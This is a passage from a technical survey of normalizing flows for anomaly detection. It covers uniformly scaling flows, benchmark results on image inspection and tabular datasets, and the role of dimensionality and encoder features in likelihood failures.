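The same methods can do much worse when the anomalies are different kinds of object. With one CIFAR-10 class as normal and the others as anomalies, FastFlow had an AUROC of only 0.667, which still beat nine older detectors. MSFlow scored 0.691 in a similar test with five normal classes and five anomalous ones. VQ-Flow raised this to 0.886, so flows on features can handle such tasks if they account for the separate groups within the normal data.

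### The case for a constant volume term

U-Flow's defect map leaves out the volume term, even though its coupling layers allow that term to vary. In *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025) propose using flows in which the term is constant. A uniformly scaling flow, like NICE, has the same Jacobian determinant at every input, so it either preserves volume or scales it by a constant factor.

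Their theoretical argument connects such flows to Deep SVDD, a detector that trains a network to map normal inputs close to a fixed centre c. The anomaly score is the squared distance between the mapped input and c. However, the network could minimise the loss by mapping every input to c, which would make the detector useless. Designers of Deep SVDD networks try to prevent this by restricting the architecture, for example by leaving out constant offsets.

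For a uniformly scaling flow f whose base distribution is a normal distribution with centre c and variance ½, the negative log-likelihood is

−log p(x) = ‖f(x) − c‖² − log |det J| + constant.

The squared distance is the Deep SVDD loss. The determinant term prevents the collapse by stopping the model from shrinking its data towards the centre, as it does in any flow.

Another advantage of uniformly scaling flows is that inputs with lower density under the model always lie farther from the centre. In RealNVP or Glow, an unlikely input can lie close to the centre because the volume term can lower its density. Abu Zaid and colleagues trained both kinds of flow on a mixture of two bell curves in up to 128 dimensions. At 128 dimensions, only the uniformly scaling flow still placed less likely points farther out. However, the full likelihoods from the two kinds of flow were about equally accurate.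 This experiment suggests that the constant volume term helps detectors that use only the distance, such as U-Flow, but not those that use the full likelihood.

The restriction also limits which distributions the flow can represent. With a constant volume term, the region where the flow's density exceeds a given value has the same volume, up to a fixed factor, as the corresponding region of the base distribution. A constant-volume flow with a normal base therefore cannot exactly fit data spread evenly over a square, because their density is the same everywhere inside it.

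Abu Zaid and colleagues then replaced the flows in three inspection systems with uniformly scaling ones. They ran each version three times on MVTec AD and on VisA, another inspection dataset, which covers 12 types of product. The table gives the mean image-level AUROC and its standard deviation across runs. CFlow is the system from the CFLOW-AD paper.

| System | Dataset | Varying volume term | Constant volume term |
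|---|---|---|---|
| FastFlow | MVTec AD | 0.913 ± 0.015 | 0.910 ± 0.009 |
| U-Flow | MVTec AD | 0.927 ± 0.046 | 0.945 ± 0.006 |
| CFlow | MVTec AD | 0.725 ± 0.128 | 0.908 ± 0.011 |
| FastFlow | VisA | 0.880 ± 0.017 | 0.877 ± 0.006 |
| U-Flow | VisA | 0.846 ± 0.067 | 0.856 ± 0.006 |
| CFlow | VisA | 0.825 ± 0.083 | 0.884 ± 0.009 |

The clearest benefit of the constant-volume versions is that their results vary much less between runs. The mean improves greatly only for CFlow. The ordinary CFlow trained very badly here compared with the AUROC of 0.983 that Yu and colleagues list for it on MVTec AD with the same type of encoder. Abu Zaid and colleagues deliberately did no tuning for individual products, and they stopped training after three passes without improvement. Their experiment shows that constant-volume flows train more reliably with a fixed recipe, but not that they would beat carefully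 tuned ordinary flows.

Some scores also fell sharply, which the averages don't show. CFlow's AUROC on metal nuts rose from 0.326 to 0.993, but on metal grids it fell from 0.977 to 0.721. FastFlow's average AUROC on MVTec AD fell by about 0.07 when its layers could only shift values, and it needed extra linear layers to recover. A constant volume term also doesn't fix the inversion on pixels, where the constant-volume Glow still gave higher likelihood to house numbers.

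### Likelihood on tables

The columns of a table are often meaningful quantities such as an amount, a temperature or an age, so a flow can use them without an encoder. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on two tables of particle-physics measurements, HEPMASS with 15 features and MiniBooNE with 50, each containing background and signal events. They trained a flow on one class and treated the other as anomalous, then swapped them. The AUROCs ranged from 0.707 to 0.876, so there was no inversion in either direction, but the two classes still overlapped considerably.

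Kim and colleagues ran a much broader test on all 47 tables in the ADBench collection. They used NICE with ten coupling layers as their density model and compared its likelihood with 13 other detectors. The table shows a selection. DRL and ICL are neural networks designed for tables. The local outlier factor compares the density of points around an input with the density around its neighbours, and an isolation forest measures how few random splits are needed to separate an input from the rest.

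| Detector | Mean AUROC | Average rank among 14 | Share of tables where it ranked ninth or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE likelihood | 0.858 | 3.7 | 6% |
| DRL | 0.836 | 5.0 | 9% |
| ICL | 0.821 | 5.7 | 26% |
| Local outlier factor | 0.817 | 6.1 | 26% |
| Isolation forest | 0.801 | 6.2 | 21% |
| PCA | 0.772 | 7.1 | 45% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.769 | 7.7 | 49% |
| DAGMM | 0.647 | 11.5 | 89% |

The flow has the best mean and the most consistent results. No table met Kim and colleagues' definition of a likelihood failure at any threshold they tried. DAGMM, the joint model that also did badly in Yoon and colleagues' tests on images, ranked ninth or lower on almost 90% of the tables.

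These results depend on clean training data. Kim and colleagues trained every detector on half of the normal rows and tested it on the other half plus all the anomalies. In practice, unlabelled data may contain some fraud or faults, and a flexible flow could learn to treat them as normal. Kim and colleagues also chose each detector's settings by its mean AUROC on the same 47 tables. They used one configuration per detector for all tables, which limits the advantage from tuning, but users without labelled anomalies couldn't choose settings this way.

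### Are tables safer because they have fewer dimensions?

Kim and colleagues argue that likelihood works on tables partly because most of the tables have fewer than 100 features, while even a small colour photograph has 3,072 values. They prove that a bound on the average likelihood gap worsens in proportion to the number of features if the features are independent and the normal data have high enough entropy to cause an inversion.

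One test on images used independent component analysis to reduce each image to a smaller set of values. The table shows the AUROC of a RealNVP flow on these values.

| Normal data | OOD data | 1,024 values | 256 values | 30 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.949 | 0.852 |
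| SVHN | CelebA | 0.998 | 0.972 | 0.948 |

Fewer dimensions weaken the inversion but do not remove it. All three inverted pairs still have an AUROC below 0.5 with only 30 values, and some tables have more than 30 columns. In the earlier example of two Gaussian groups with a shared centre, the inversion appeared with a single feature, and with ten features the AUROC fell to 0.02. Having few columns would not prevent an inversion for anomalies of this kind, so they are probably rare in ADBench. Fraud and faults may more often produce extreme values or unusual combinations, which a density model is well suited to detect.

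The other reason is that table columns are less strongly related to each other than pixels are. Kim and colleagues measure this by dividing the estimated intrinsic dimension of the data by the number of features. The ratio is about 0.003 for CIFAR-10 and 0.002 for SVHN, but ranges from 0.39 to 0.81 for four tables they list. A low ratio means a few underlying quantities determine most of the features, which makes it easier for a flow to predict one feature from the others.

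As further evidence, they looked at 25 tables where the flow was not among the two best detectors. The ratio was below 0.3 for 64% of these tables and below 0.5 for 84%. But they don't give these figures for the tables where the flow did best. If most of those tables also have low ratios, the ratio can't explain the difference in performance.

### Features that do not separate the anomalies

ADBench also includes ten sets of embeddings from images and text. Kim and colleagues compared the same kind of flow with six neural detectors on these sets, and the flow had the highest AUROC on nine of them. The scores vary widely.

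| Embeddings | NICE likelihood | Best of six rivals |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.953 | 0.941 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.946 | 0.938 |
| MVTec AD | 0.910 | 0.887 |
| AG News (news articles) | 0.759 | 0.725 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.697 | 0.675 |
| SVHN | 0.584 | 0.577 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.501 | 0.540 |

All seven detectors score between 0.52 and 0.59 on the SVHN embeddings and between 0.46 and 0.54 on IMDB. The embeddings probably record little of what distinguishes the anomalies, so no score can recover it. The likelihood isn't inverted here. The MVTec AD result is also well below FastFlow's 0.994, perhaps because a small scratch barely changes a single summary of the whole image but stands out in a map with hundreds of positions.

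Kim and colleagues attribute the good results on embeddings to the embeddings' higher ratio of intrinsic dimension to number of features. The estimated intrinsic dimensions are 23 for CIFAR-10 and 18 for SVHN, out of 1,000 features, compared with 11 and 7 for the raw pixels. However, the ratios for the embeddings are only about 0.02, far below those of the four tables. They are nearly equal for the two datasets, although the flow does very well on one and hardly better than guessing on the other. The encoder's representation of the anomalies therefore explains the results better than the ratio does.

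A flow can also perform poorly on features that a network computes for its own task. In *DAAIN*, von Baußnern, Otterbach and colleagues (2021) monitored a network that labels each part of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. They fitted a flow to 1,784 of the network's internal activations, spread evenly across the layers and the image. The unfamiliar inputs were street scenes with fog, frost, altered colours or a vertical flip, and images modified to mislead the network.

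The flow did not give these inputs lower likelihoods than ordinary street scenes. Von Baußnern and colleagues concluded that density alone could not detect them, and compared the result to the inversion that Nalisnick and colleagues had found on pixels. Their scores suggest weak detection rather than the near-total inversion of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The squared length of the flow's output, which ranks inputs by the base term alone, had an AUROC of 0.673 averaged over all the altered images, though this was the best result from several configurations.

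To fix this, they kept the flow's outputs but changed the score. They fitted a histogram to each output on ordinary street scenes and added up how unusual a new image's values were. This raised the AUROC to 0.723. A histogram can flag a value close to zero if ordinary scenes rarely produce it, whereas the base density is high for every value near zero.
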